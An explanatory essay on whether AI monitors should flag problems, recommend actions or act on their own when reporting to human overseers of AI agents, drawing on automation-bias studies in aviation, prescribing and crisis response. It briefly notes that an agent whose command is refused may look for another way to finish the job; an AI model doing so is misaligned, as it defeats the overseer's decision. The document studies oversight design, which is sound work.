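# Whether AI monitors should flag concerns or recommend actions to human overseers

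## What a monitor can tell an overseer

An AI monitor is an AI system that watches the work of another AI system or a person and reports problems to a human overseer, who can allow, stop or change the work. AI agents carry out long tasks on their own, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Companies use monitors largely because these agents produce more activity than anyone has time to read.

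*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. The overseer watches how the system runs and intervenes when professional judgement, agreed criteria or the law call for it. The paper treats this watching as a signal detection problem, in which a person picks up cues until the evidence is strong enough to justify intervening. A monitor changes which cues reach the overseer and in what form. It can describe a problem, recommend a response, show the raw material without comment, or act by itself and report afterwards. Researchers and designers disagree about which of these serves the overseer best.

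### Six messages about one deletion

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to delete unused tables from a company's database. The agent prepares a command to delete a table called `orders_archive`. A monitor checks every command before it runs and finds that the invoicing program still uses this table each night. The command waits while the engineer, who is the overseer here, reads the monitor's message. That message could take any of these forms.

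| Form | What the engineer reads |
|---|---|
| Bare flag | This command risks destroying data that is still in use. |
| Flag with probability | This command risks destroying data that is still in use (estimated probability 85%). |
| Evidence display | Table: `orders_archive`. Last read: 02:00 today, by the invoicing program. Last backup: nine days ago. |
| List of options | You can run the command, refuse it, or back up the table and then run it. |
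| Single recommendation | Refuse this command. |
| Block with notice | The monitor has stopped this command. The table is unchanged. |

A flag describes a problem or risk without naming an action. Adding a probability lets the overseer treat a likely disaster differently from a remote one, provided that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 85 of every 100 warnings given an 85% probability turn out to be right. A recommendation names the action to take. An evidence display shows the material behind a judgement without stating the judgement.

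Leaving the judgement out does not make a message neutral. *Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper on AI decision support, holds that any system that recommends a course of action has to presuppose value judgements. A descriptive system leaves those judgements to the person, but the paper holds that it is still biased towards certain goals. The evidence display above shows the invoicing program and the age of the backup, but not what the company pays to store the table or whether the table holds personal data that the company has a duty to erase. The display's three lines are accurate, but they would give a one-sided picture to an engineer who cared about storage costs or personal data.

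Working systems often both report information and recommend actions. HL7's *CDS Hooks*, a technical standard for connecting advice software to hospital records, has the software reply with "cards". A card can give information, offer suggestions for the clinician to accept or reject, or link to further material.

### Where each message enters the decision

Psychologists and engineers who study automation have a standard way of sorting such messages, set out in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000) by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens. The paper divides the work of responding to a situation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. A radar screen automates much of the gathering and leaves the rest of the work to the controller,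 while an autopilot carries out the action.

The evidence display belongs mainly to the gathering stage. The monitor has fetched the access log and the backup date, and the engineer must work out what they mean together. A bare flag goes one stage further, since "risks destroying data that is still in use" is already a conclusion from the log. Adding a probability refines that conclusion within the same stage. The monitor enters the next stage, choosing an action, when it lists options, and it takes a larger part in that choice when it recommends only one. Parasuraman and his co-authors used a ten-level scale for this stage. Near the bottom, the computer offers a full set of alternatives. A little higher it suggests one, and well above that it acts and then informs the person. The block with notice corresponds to that higher level, and it also involves the fourth stage because the monitor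 carries out its own choice.

A flag informs the overseer's choice of action, while a recommendation proposes an action. This distinction is less clear in practice, because a flag can imply an action when the overseer has few options. If the engineer's screen has only "run" and "refuse" buttons, a flag that the data is in use points to "refuse" almost as plainly as a recommendation would. If the engineer could also rename the table, restore a backup, question the agent or call the invoicing team, they would still have to decide which response the flag calls for.

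### How a message leads an overseer wrong

A monitor can be wrong when it sends any of these messages, and also when it sends none. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA on decision aids in aviation, distinguishes two kinds of human error that can result. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it. They make a commission error when they follow an automated directive or warning without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it.

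In the database example, an omission error might occur if the agent's next command deletes a table of refund records that the finance team reads once a quarter. The monitor checks only the past month's log, finds no use of the table and sends nothing. The engineer takes the silence as clearance and lets the command run, though a glance at the table's name would have raised a doubt. A commission error might occur if the monitor wrongly concludes that an earlier deletion damaged the order records and recommends restoring last night's backup. The engineer restores it and wipes out a day of genuine orders, even though the order records were open in another window and showed no damage.

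An alert can cause a commission error without recommending an action. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), 120 senior medical students prescribed from lists of medicines in nine simulated cases, each with one drug that was dangerous for the patient. The software's alerts warned of a problem, and the student could remove the drug or override the alert with a reason. When the software raised a false alert about a safe medicine, students left that medicine out in 64% of cases, compared with 7% without the software. When it gave no alert about the dangerous drug, they missed the danger in 78% of cases, compared with 49% without the software. With correct alerts, they missed it in 8%. The researchers had told the students that alerts were occasionally wrong and that the drug reference, which was a click away, should settle any conflict.

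Both errors stem from a tendency usually called automation bias, in which people follow automated output instead of doing their own checking. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, apply the term to AI systems and warn that the bias erodes a user's ability to meaningfully control them. Complacency is narrower and means that an overseer checks less because they expect the system to catch problems, as when the engineer stops reading the agent's commands altogether. But less checking cannot explain every case. Lyell and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which some people opened all the information they needed and still followed the faulty advice, an effect researchers call "looking but not seeing".

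Skitka's own experiment shows both errors in the same people. Eighty undergraduates flew simulated flights, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. They knew that the aid could fail and that the instruments were always right. On six of the 100 events the aid gave no alert, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six others the aid gave a wrong instruction, which students followed 3.92 times on average, and only one student never followed any of them.

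Students with the aid still did better over the whole session, giving about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for students without it. They also underrated the aid, estimating its accuracy at roughly 82% when it was 94%. Overtrust is therefore unlikely to explain their errors, and a notice saying that the monitor makes mistakes would probably not have prevented them.

Over-reliance means following a system when it is wrong, and under-reliance means ignoring it when it is right. Under-reliance often results from alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention as alerts become more numerous, repetitive or irrelevant.

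An override is a decision to go against a monitor's flag or recommendation. The override rate is the share of messages that people override, and on its own it reveals little about safety. Override quality is the share of overrides that prove right when someone reviews the case afterwards. Suppose a monitor sends 100 flags about database commands and only ten concern real problems. One engineer overrides 92 flags, covering all 90 false alarms and two real problems, so 98% of the overrides are right. Another engineer overrides only 50, but eight of those concern real problems, so 84% of the overrides are right. The second engineer follows the monitor more often but lets through four times as many real problems.

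### Why so much of the evidence comes from hospitals

Computers have sent clinicians messages of this kind for half a century. In the crossover study *Protocol-based computer reminders* (McDonald, 1976), physicians in an outpatient clinic received computer prompts to order a test, examine a symptom or change a treatment. For example, if a patient took a diuretic, the physician received a prompt to check the patient's blood potassium. Physicians who received prompts took the recommended action significantly more often than those who did not, regardless of their experience.

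Prescribing software has since made such messages routine, and few other fields have records as good. The software logs each alert, what the clinician did next and often a stated reason. The HL7 standard includes a channel that returns the outcome of each piece of advice to the service that gave it. Reviewers can also use the patient's chart to judge later whether the clinician was right to override an alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam et al., 2020) covers 23 studies that did this. Typically a pharmacist or physician compared the clinician's reason with published guidelines and the chart. Where two reviewers judged the same overrides, agreement was high, between 0.79 and 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

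In these reviews, "appropriate" means that the reason was acceptable under the guidelines, not that the patient was unharmed. Only five of the 23 studies looked at harm from the drugs. Even so, no evidence base of similar size exists for people who oversee AI agents, and arguments about monitors rely heavily on the hospital studies.

How far that record carries over is a matter of judgement. The largest difference is that a drug alert concerns the reader's own decision, an order they have just written, while a message from an AI monitor usually concerns an action a machine is about to take. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish a task layer, where people and AI systems do the work, from an oversight layer, where people watch that work and intervene. In their account, one person can hold both roles, such as a radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool and also reports its faults. The prescriber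 who reads an alert is mostly in the task layer, while the engineer reviewing the agent's command is in the oversight layer.

The prescriber knows why they chose the drug and may know things about the patient that the software does not, which is why many overrides are right. The engineer did not write the command and may not know why the agent chose that table, so they have less private knowledge to weigh against the monitor's message. Hospital figures are therefore likely to overstate how often overseers of agents are right to override. Pride probably biases the comparison in the opposite direction, since a clinician has to admit a mistake to accept an alert and the engineer does not.

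AI monitors and prescribing alerts also differ in how they work. Much prescribing software applies fixed rules about known drugs, so a clinician can learn which alerts are worth reading. Gaube and colleagues note that the signals from AI systems are often probabilistic, that they drift over time, and that some appear only across many outputs. A prescription also does not change by itself after an alert, whereas an agent may look for another way to finish the job if the engineer refuses its command. Reviewers of AI oversight also have no equivalent of a prescribing guideline for judging, a month later, whether the engineer should have allowed the deletion.

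The overseer's position also matters. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary by Davy van de Sande and two co-authors, who argue that a clinician's judgement protects patients only if the clinician knows the system, has time to assess its output, has the authority to challenge it and can intervene in practice. Prescribers generally have the authority to change their own orders. An engineer who supervises a dozen agents may also have the authority to intervene, but only about four seconds to assess each message.

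### Wording and information

Studies of messages often mix two questions: whether wording matters when the information stays the same, and whether the amount of information matters.

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) comes close to isolating the effect of wording. Participants read summaries of calls to a crisis hotline and chose between medical help and the police. Some saw a language model's output as a recommendation to call the police, and others saw the same output as a flag for risk of violence. When the model favoured medical help, the second group saw no flag. All participants were told to call the police only if they believed the person might turn violent, so under these instructions a flag pointed to the same action as the recommendation. Any difference between the groups therefore came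 from the wording.

Real cases are rarely this simple, because the person does not always have a rule for responding to the problem. If company policy forbids deleting data in use, "Refuse this command" adds nothing to the flag. But from "Back up the table, then run the command", the engineer also learns that a backup is possible and that the monitor has found nothing else wrong. An experiment comparing this recommendation with a bare flag would vary both wording and information, so it could not show which one influenced the engineer. Similarly, Skitka's aid announced the event and named the button in one message, so the students' commission errors do not show whether the description or the instruction misled them.

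*Physician response to computer reminders* (McDonald, Wilson and McCabe, 1980) was an early test of how the amount of information in a reminder affects the response. Its 31 participants, mostly doctors in training, responded to 38.4% of the relevant clinical events with reminders and 19.8% without them. The researchers then added references to the medical literature and kept copies of the articles in the clinic. The references did not significantly change what the participants did, and none of them borrowed an article. This counts against the idea that more supporting material always helps. It is weaker evidence against showing facts about the case at hand, because an article on potassium takes a busy doctor longer to read than a line with this patient's potassium level.

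### Four positions

People who agree that a monitor should report what it finds disagree about what the report should contain. Some think the monitor should flag the problem and leave the choice of action to the overseer, so that the overseer keeps using their own judgement. Others think it should recommend an action, because a busy person needs to know what to do and a description alone too often leads to no action. A third group wants the monitor to show its evidence but withhold its verdict, so that the overseer forms an opinion before seeing the monitor's. A fourth group would let the monitor act by itself in most cases and ask a person only rarely, because they think human attention is too scarce for every alarm.

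## The case for flagging the problem and leaving the decision open

Every monitor is sometimes wrong, and people who favour flags argue that an overseer is more likely to notice a mistake while still working out what to do. Suppose the invoicing program moved to a new table yesterday, but an old job that nobody switched off still reads `orders_archive` each night. The monitor detects the nightly read and raises an alarm. An engineer who reads "This command risks destroying data that is still in use" can compare that claim with what they know, and may remember the move. An engineer who reads "Refuse this command" would have to guess the monitor's reason before they could doubt it.

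The flag also leaves the engineer to choose between refusing the command, backing up the table and calling the invoicing team. They have to think about the data to make that choice, and may discover the monitor's mistake as they do.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, reports that clinicians often cannot reliably tell good AI advice from bad, and that their decisions get substantially worse when an AI system recommends the wrong thing. This shows a weakness in recommendations, but to show that flags do better, researchers have to give comparable groups of people the same wrong output, as a flag for one group and a recommendation for the other.

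### Pilots and simulated ice

Crocoll and Coury's *Status or Recommendation* (1990) is an early comparison of this kind, based on a simulated air-defence task. An imperfect aid gave some participants information about an aircraft's status and others a recommendation. Wrong recommendations harmed performance more than wrong status information did.

Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder studied the question in a flight simulator in 2001. Ice on an aircraft can cause a stall, in which the airflow over a wing or the tail breaks down and the surface loses lift. Pilots need to know where the ice is, because recovering from a tail stall requires nearly the opposite actions to recovering from a wing stall. They often have little information about the ice. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes a survey in which 93% of 386 regional airline pilots said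 they detected ice mainly by looking for it, although they cannot see the tail from the cockpit.

Sarter and Schroeder divided 27 commercial pilots into three groups of nine. One group flew without an aid. A second had a "status display", which showed where the ice was, and the third had a "command display", which showed how to respond. Each pilot flew 20 landing approaches in a simulator that reproduced the shaking of an iced aircraft. Eight approaches had ice on the wings, eight had ice on the tail and four had no ice. The aids were right 70% of the time.

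Pilots with either display did better than pilots without one when the information was correct, and worse when it was wrong. Bragg and colleagues, who include Sarter, give stall rates of 30% without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. Those rates do not distinguish between the two displays, but Sarter and Schroeder reported that wrong information was particularly harmful with the command display, and also when the type of icing was unfamiliar.

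If these rates applied equally to every approach, pilots whose aid was right 70% of the time would stall on about 39% of approaches (0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 89%), which is worse than having no aid. By this rough estimate, the aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to do as well as having no aid. Skitka's aid was right on 94% of events, and her students did better with it overall, although their task was very different.

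The experiment partly supports flags. Wrong information hurt pilots less when they were told only where the ice was, perhaps because they still had to choose a response and could check the location against the shaking they felt. But a wrong status display still left them worse off than no display, which weakens the case for flags. A false description can mislead a person almost as a false instruction does, especially when training ties each description to one response.

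Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues reached a slightly different conclusion, that the choice should depend on the situation. They wrote that a command display may be better when a pilot must react at once, as in a stall, even if it will sometimes be wrong. They favoured the status display when the pilot has more time or when a wrong action would have very severe consequences. By that reasoning, an engineer should usually get a flag if the agent waits for an answer, but might be better off with a recommendation when there are only four seconds to review each message.

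With only nine pilots in each group, the experiment is also too small to show precisely how much the form of the message matters.

### The crisis hotline

The crisis hotline experiment by Adam and colleagues had many more participants and gave some of them a model whose errors followed a pattern. They recruited 438 clinicians from hospitals in the United States and Canada and 516 non-experts through social media and university email lists. In each of eight cases, participants chose between medical help and the police for a man in a mental health crisis.

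The researchers assigned each man's race and religion at random. The same emergency could involve a white man for one participant and an African-American man for another, and some summaries mentioned that the man was Muslim. If participants sent the police more often to African-American or Muslim men, differences between the emergencies could not explain it.

A baseline group of 102 clinicians and 108 non-experts decided without AI. The other participants formed four groups, each with 79 to 90 clinicians and 94 to 114 non-experts. They saw output from one of two versions of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The researchers had trained one version on 2,000 short sentences so that it would suggest calling the police far more often for African-American and Muslim men. The other version treated racial and religious groups alike. Each group of participants saw one version's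 output, worded either as a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or as a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence").

The results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and an odds ratio is the odds in one situation divided by the odds in another. A ratio of 1 means no difference. For example, if a clinician would send the police to 30% of white men, an odds ratio of 1.54 means the clinician would send the police to about 40% of African-American men in the same circumstances.

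| | Unbiased recommendation | Biased recommendation | Unbiased flag | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Clinicians** | | | | |
| Police for African-American men, compared with white men | 0.72 | 1.54* | 0.99 | 1.12 |
| Police for Muslim men, compared with men whose religion was not mentioned | 0.98 | 1.49* | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Police when the model's output pointed to the police | 2.74* | 2.82* | 1.57* | 0.87 |
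| **Non-experts** | | | | |
| Police for African-American men, compared with white men | 0.89 | 1.55* | 1.14 | 1.02 |
| Police for Muslim men, compared with men whose religion was not mentioned | 1.07 | 1.72* | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Police when the model's output pointed to the police | 2.87* | 3.82* | 1.18 | 0.99 |

*An asterisk marks a ratio that differs significantly from 1.*

Without AI, neither clinicians nor non-experts treated the men significantly differently by race or religion, though Adam and colleagues caution that a name or an accent might have revealed prejudices that a plain statement of race did not. Both groups sent the police significantly more often to African-American and Muslim men when the biased model gave recommendations, but neither group did so when the same model gave flags instead. Clinical experience did not clearly protect against the biased recommendations.

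The researchers conclude that recommendations seemed to encourage blind acceptance, while flags gave people enough leeway to correct the model's mistakes. This is the most direct evidence for flagging, because the model's output was the same single bit in both conditions.

### Did people correct the model or ignore it?

The third row for each group gives a reason to doubt that conclusion, because flags also weakened the influence of the unbiased model. Clinicians' odds ratio for following it fell from 2.74 with recommendations to 1.57 with flags, and non-experts' fell from 2.87 to 1.18, which does not differ significantly from 1. Non-experts barely responded to flags from either model, so they may have escaped the bias only because they ignored the flags. People who ignore a monitor's flags avoid its errors but also get no help from it.

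Clinicians followed flags from the unbiased model and not from the biased one, which makes them look more discerning. But the biased model also pointed toward calling the police more often overall, and Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have found it unreasonable to call them that often. If so, they were reacting to the number of flags and may never have noticed the racial pattern. A model with the same bias but fewer flags might have influenced them more.

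The researchers analysed each group separately, and the paper's main results do not include a test of the difference between flags and recommendations. A significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in another do not by themselves show that the groups differ. For clinicians' treatment of African-American men, the 95% confidence intervals overlap widely, running from 1.06 to 2.25 with biased recommendations and from 0.76 to 1.65 with biased flags.

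The groups contained different people, so the published intervals allow a rough test of the gap between biased recommendations and biased flags. For clinicians, the p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least that large if wording made no difference, is about 0.25 for race and 0.03 for religion. For non-experts, it is about 0.07 for race and 0.003 for religion. The evidence that flags reduced bias is therefore fairly good for religion and weak for race.

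The evidence that people followed the biased model less when it used flags than when it made recommendations is strong, with p-values below 0.001 for both clinicians and non-experts. The evidence that clinicians followed the unbiased model's flags more than the biased model's is much weaker, with a p-value of about 0.05 by the same method. The case that flags have less influence is therefore stronger than the case that people use them with more discernment.

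The flags may have had less influence partly because they appeared only when the model found a risk of violence. When the model favoured medical help over the police, the recommendation groups saw a message and the flag groups saw nothing. The absence of a flag carried the same information, but it is easier to overlook. Some of the recommendations' extra influence could therefore come from these calls. An experiment could test this by showing the flag groups "no risk of violence found" whenever there was no flag.

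### When weaker influence helps

Whether an overseer should want a less influential monitor depends on how often the monitor is right. Suppose the overseer has two options and the monitor's message points to one of them. Changing a recommendation into a flag makes people reject more of the wrong messages, and also more of the right ones. Let *p* be the share of messages that are right, *g* the increase in the share of wrong messages that people reject, and *h* the increase in the share of right messages that they reject. Flags lead to more correct decisions only if

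(1 − *p*) × *g* > *p* × *h*.

*g* must be more than 2.3 times as large as *h* if the monitor is right 70% of the time, more than nine times as large at 90%, and more than 99 times as large at 99%. For example, suppose flags lead engineers to reject 60% of wrong messages instead of 20%, and 8% of right messages instead of 2%. Out of 1,000 messages, engineers would make 78 more correct decisions if the monitor is right 70% of the time, but 14 fewer if it is right 90% of the time. Real values for *g* and *h* can't be calculated from the hotline study, because it measured disparities and adherence and did not score individual decisions as right or wrong.

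Some mistakes also do more harm than others. If the monitor wrongly advises the engineer to refuse a deletion, a cleanup job waits until tomorrow, but if the engineer ignores a correct warning, the company may lose its order records. It is therefore acceptable for a monitor to be persuasive when it mostly advises people to stop and wait. The case for flags is stronger when the recommended action can itself do harm, such as overwriting a day of genuine orders with an old backup, or sending armed police to a man who is frightened but not violent.

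### Evidence from newer systems

Adam and colleagues collected their data between May and December 2021, about a year before ChatGPT appeared. Because the researchers biased GPT-2 on purpose and participants saw only a short message, the model's weakness matters less than it might seem. But people may have changed how they use AI advice since 2021, and a current monitor can explain its flag in a paragraph, while GPT-2 gave only a yes-or-no signal.

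Researchers have not settled the question of wording since then. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people judged from images whether someone was over 21 after an AI system told them which answer was "more likely". The paper suggests that people may not treat such a message as evidence of a known strength. It does not compare "more likely" with an explicit recommendation or a calibrated probability, and leaves that to future experiments.

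Other recent experiments also vary the form of AI help, and some show that descriptions can mislead too. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online participants made decisions about tutoring with AI help in the form of labels, written reasoning or highlighted text. When the AI was wrong, people given any of these made more errors than people without AI. With labels alone, tutors were wrong in 66% of such cases and online participants in about 76%. The false drug alerts in Lyell and colleagues' study had a similar effect, although they only warned of a problem.

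Less directive help can also lose the benefit of a good model. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared people who saw a model's two candidate answers with people who worked through smaller subtasks without seeing those answers. Those who saw the answers adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. The subtask group showed no sign of this over-reliance, but it did not benefit from the model's correct answers. On questions the model got right, people who saw its answers scored 17 percentage points higher than people without help and 25 points higher than the subtask group.

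The most serious recent challenge to the case for flagging comes from intensive care. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, studied 228 US critical care physicians. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and physicians treat the resulting low blood pressure with fluids and vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. The researchers chose six difficult cases. For each, a panel of five specialists had already rated 14 to 16 possible treatments.

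An AI system gave each physician one of three kinds of advice: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. The researchers expected the less directive forms to leave physicians more room for their own reasoning. They also withheld the advice on one randomly chosen case per physician to see how physicians did alone.

| Advice | Decisions that matched a top-rated treatment | Expected result if physicians had always followed the advice |
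|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians given a single recommendation did significantly better than those given options to avoid, even though the recommendations were often poor. None of the three groups given advice differed significantly from physicians without it, so the study does not establish that recommendations improve on unaided judgement. But it is evidence against the assumption that a recommendation stops physicians from using their own judgement, because those given one chose a top-rated treatment almost 25 percentage points more often than they would have by always following the system's recommendation.

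They did so largely by adjusting the advice. A physician who saw a poor recommendation often chose a neighbouring treatment, such as the same amount of fluid with a different decision about vasopressors. When the advice was poor, physicians who chose a neighbouring treatment did far better than those who chose something further away. Seven participants wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the case, and five of them had received a single recommendation. One felt that "someone else was watching over me judging my decision".

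The warnings sometimes steered physicians away from good treatments. When the warnings were poor, physicians chose the treatments they were warned against only 4.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% for physicians without advice. Twenty-three participants said they would rather see what to do than what not to do.

Options to avoid differ from ordinary flags because they warn about treatments, while a flag such as "this patient's kidneys are failing" describes the patient. Sivaraman and colleagues therefore tested something different from the hotline experiment, and both results can be right. People in the hotline experiment who doubted the advice could only accept it or reject it entirely, whereas a physician with 14 or more treatments could move part of the way towards the advice. Recommendations may do less harm when overseers can modify them, but an engineer who can only click "run" or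 "refuse" is in a similar position to the people in the hotline experiment.

The physicians were also experts with detailed case notes. They chose the exact recommended treatment 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% without advice, and the increase was about as large for poor advice as for good. An overseer who knew less about the case would have had less chance of finding a better treatment similar to the recommended one.

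*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) found that a summary of information improved time-critical medical decisions only when a recommendation came with it. But in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checking facts did best when they saw evidence without a verdict. The evidence helped them when the AI was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong.

### Whose values the decision expresses

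Another argument for flags would apply even to a monitor that never got a fact wrong. To recommend an action, a monitor has to weigh the consequences against each other, and the overseer might weigh them differently.

The philosopher Jannik Zeiser develops this argument in *Owning Decisions*. Zeiser separates two questions that people often conflate under the word "responsibility": who deserves praise or blame for a decision (accountability), and whose decision it was, in the sense of whose values it expressed (attributability). A lenient judge's sentences, for example, express the judge's leniency. An "attributability gap" arises when a tool's built-in values significantly affect a decision and the person making the decision has not endorsed those values.

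Zeiser's example is Susan, a recruiter who uses software to rank job applicants. She values diversity and specialist skills and is wary of workaholics, but she cannot tell how the software weighs experience against education. If she hires the top-ranked candidate, her choice partly expresses priorities she never adopted, even if every fact in the ranking is correct. The same could be true if the software happened to share her priorities, since Zeiser thinks that an accidental match is not enough and that Susan would have to understand and accept the software's priorities.

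A recommendation involves value judgements about the goal, the acceptable means and how much side effects matter. If software reports only that a mole may be cancerous, the patient and doctor can remove it, watch it or leave it alone, depending on how they weigh the risks and burdens of treatment. In the database example, recommending "Refuse this command" means treating the invoicing program as more important than the cost of storage or any duty to erase personal data. If the monitor only flags the problem, the engineer decides which of these matters most.

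Some evidence suggests that the public cares whether an AI system recommends a conclusion or only provides information. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, potential patients judged descriptions of medical consultations. They trusted a physician's decision less when an AI system had suggested a preliminary diagnosis during the consultation than when it had supplied only supplementary analyses or images. Some said they wanted diagnosis left to a human expert. These answers show what people find acceptable, but not which arrangement produces better care.

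The main reply is Zeiser's own point that descriptions are not neutral either. Someone has to decide what a system should detect, what data it should learn from and which errors matter most. The hotline flag, for example, reported a risk of violence by the man in crisis. A designer could have built a flag for the risk that police would harm him, since Adam and colleagues note that calling the police to a nonviolent crisis may put the patient in danger. Both flags could be accurate about the same call, but they would push people toward opposite decisions.

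A flag also needs a threshold. Suppose a missed problem does harm *M* and a needless flag does harm *F*. A monitor that estimates a probability *p* of a problem should send a flag when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). A company that thinks a lost table is 50 times as bad as an interruption should want a flag whenever the probability exceeds about 2%, while one that thinks it only four times as bad should wait until the probability exceeds 20%. At a probability of 10%, only the first company's engineer gets a flag, although the facts are the same. Engineers could apply their own thresholds if the monitor stated the probability and also reported cases below its usual cut-off.

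The difference between flags and recommendations is therefore one of degree, and Zeiser suggests that attributability may come in degrees as well. A flag usually contains fewer value judgements than a recommendation does, but they can be harder to spot, because "this data is still in use" sounds like a plain fact, while "refuse this command" clearly favours one option.

Some of Zeiser's remedies would still allow recommendations. A person can keep ownership of a decision if they understand and endorse the values behind a recommendation, or if they can adjust the tool to match their own values. For example, an engineer may have told the monitor to protect live data above everything except legal duties to erase it. They can then accept "Refuse this command" as an application of their own priorities. The objection to recommendations is stronger when a vendor chose the monitor's priorities and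 the engineer cannot see them. It is weaker when the overseer's personal values should play little part, such as when a company has already decided that nobody may delete data in use.

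## The case for recommending an action

A warning that recommends no response leaves most of the work to the engineer. After reading "This command risks destroying data that is still in use", they still have to find out which program uses the table, who maintains that program, whether a recent backup exists and whether the cleanup can wait. An engineer supervising a dozen agents may agree with the warning and intend to look into it, but run the command an hour later without doing so because the agent is still waiting. The recommendation "Back up the table, then run the command" spares them most of this investigation, and the monitor has already read the logs it needs to recommend this.

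People who favour recommendations think most good warnings fail because the reader believes them but then does nothing, or does the easiest thing. If so, the weak influence of flags in the hotline experiment by Adam and colleagues is a defect, at least when the monitor is usually right.

Many clinicians say they want to be told the next step. In a survey for *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, 17 of 19 physicians wanted a decision aid for treating injured children to name the recommended treatment, and 15 wanted it to give a probability. In a later interview, one physician said that a display reading "medium risk" would leave them wondering "is it recommended, or is it not?" But people don't always do better with the help they ask for, so the case for recommendations has to rest on trials that measure how well people perform with them.

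### What makes medical advice software work

The best-known support comes from a review of 70 studies that Kensaku Kawamoto and colleagues published in the *British Medical Journal* in 2005. They examined why some systems for advising clinicians changed practice and others didn't. Four features independently predicted success: the system gave its advice automatically during normal work, gave it when and where the clinician was deciding, ran on a computer (some systems of the time were manual), and offered recommendations rather than just assessments. An assessment, such as "this patient's blood pressure is above target", is close to a flag. Cardiovascular Business' *Clinical Decision Support* quotes the review's finding that 94% of the 32 systems with all four features significantly improved practice. Across all the trials, the figure was 68%.

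The better results of systems that recommended an action are weak evidence that the recommendations caused the improvement, because those systems also differed from the others in many other ways. Suppose researchers review 40 systems that recommend an action and 40 that only describe the problem. Thirty-two of the systems that recommend deliver their messages automatically, compared with eight of those that describe. Suppose too that automatic systems succeed 80% of the time and the rest 30% of the time, whatever their messages say. The systems that recommend will then succeed 70% of the time and those that describe only 40%, even though recommending has no effect.

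Kawamoto and colleagues used a regression to separate the features statistically, but a regression can only adjust for recorded differences, and how well doctors understand a problem is hard to record. A designer can easily write a recommendation when everyone agrees on the answer, as with an overdue vaccination, and clinicians may also be most willing to follow a computer on those problems.

Counting the features of successful systems gives even weaker evidence. *Benefits of Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a literature review on chronic diseases, classed 34 of 49 systems as successful and found that treatment recommendations and flagging were both among their most common features. This could mean that both work, or just that designers like to include both.

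Later reviews of the same type have disagreed. In 2013 Pavel Roshanov and colleagues compared 162 randomised trials. *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing* reports that the more successful systems in that review tended to advise patients as well as practitioners, and to require a reason from anyone who overrode a recommendation. But Roshanov's team did not confirm the benefit of automatic advice, the strongest predictor in Kawamoto's analysis.

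A better method is to compare two versions of the same software that differ in one feature. *A systematic review of trials evaluating success factors of interventions* (Van de Velde, Heselmans and colleagues, 2018) collected 66 trials that made such comparisons.

| Change to the software | Effect on how often clinicians followed recommended practice |
|---|---|
| Advice appears automatically instead of on request | +22.2 percentage points (median of three trials) |
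| Advice takes more of the patient's own data into account | +6.2 points in one trial, +3.0 in three others (median) |
| Clinician must respond to the advice | +0.1 points in one trial, −2.0 in three others (median) |
| Message includes a recommendation | −0.4 points in one trial, +1.0 in another |

By these figures, adding a recommendation made almost no difference, and neither did requiring a response. The most useful changes were showing clinicians the message without being asked and tailoring it to the patient. However, only two trials tested the effect of a recommendation on practice, and most of the 66 trials had a high risk of bias. The comparison therefore casts doubt on Kawamoto's finding but does not show that the opposite is true.

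The choice between flagging and recommending also has limited stakes, because a message's wording can explain only part of the effect of advice software, which is usually modest. Janice Kwan and colleagues pooled 122 studies in 2020 and found that advice software of all kinds raised the share of patients who received the desired care by 5.8 percentage points, with wide variation between studies. Clinical results, such as patients reaching a treatment target, improved even less.

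### From kidney alerts to kidney advice

A series of trials on kidney injury more closely resembles AI monitoring, because the software detects something the clinician may have missed. Acute kidney injury is an abrupt drop in the kidneys' ability to filter blood. It affects about 15% of hospital patients and causes no symptoms of its own, and clinicians record it in fewer than half of the patients who have it. Software can detect it from a rise in creatinine, a waste product measured in routine blood tests.

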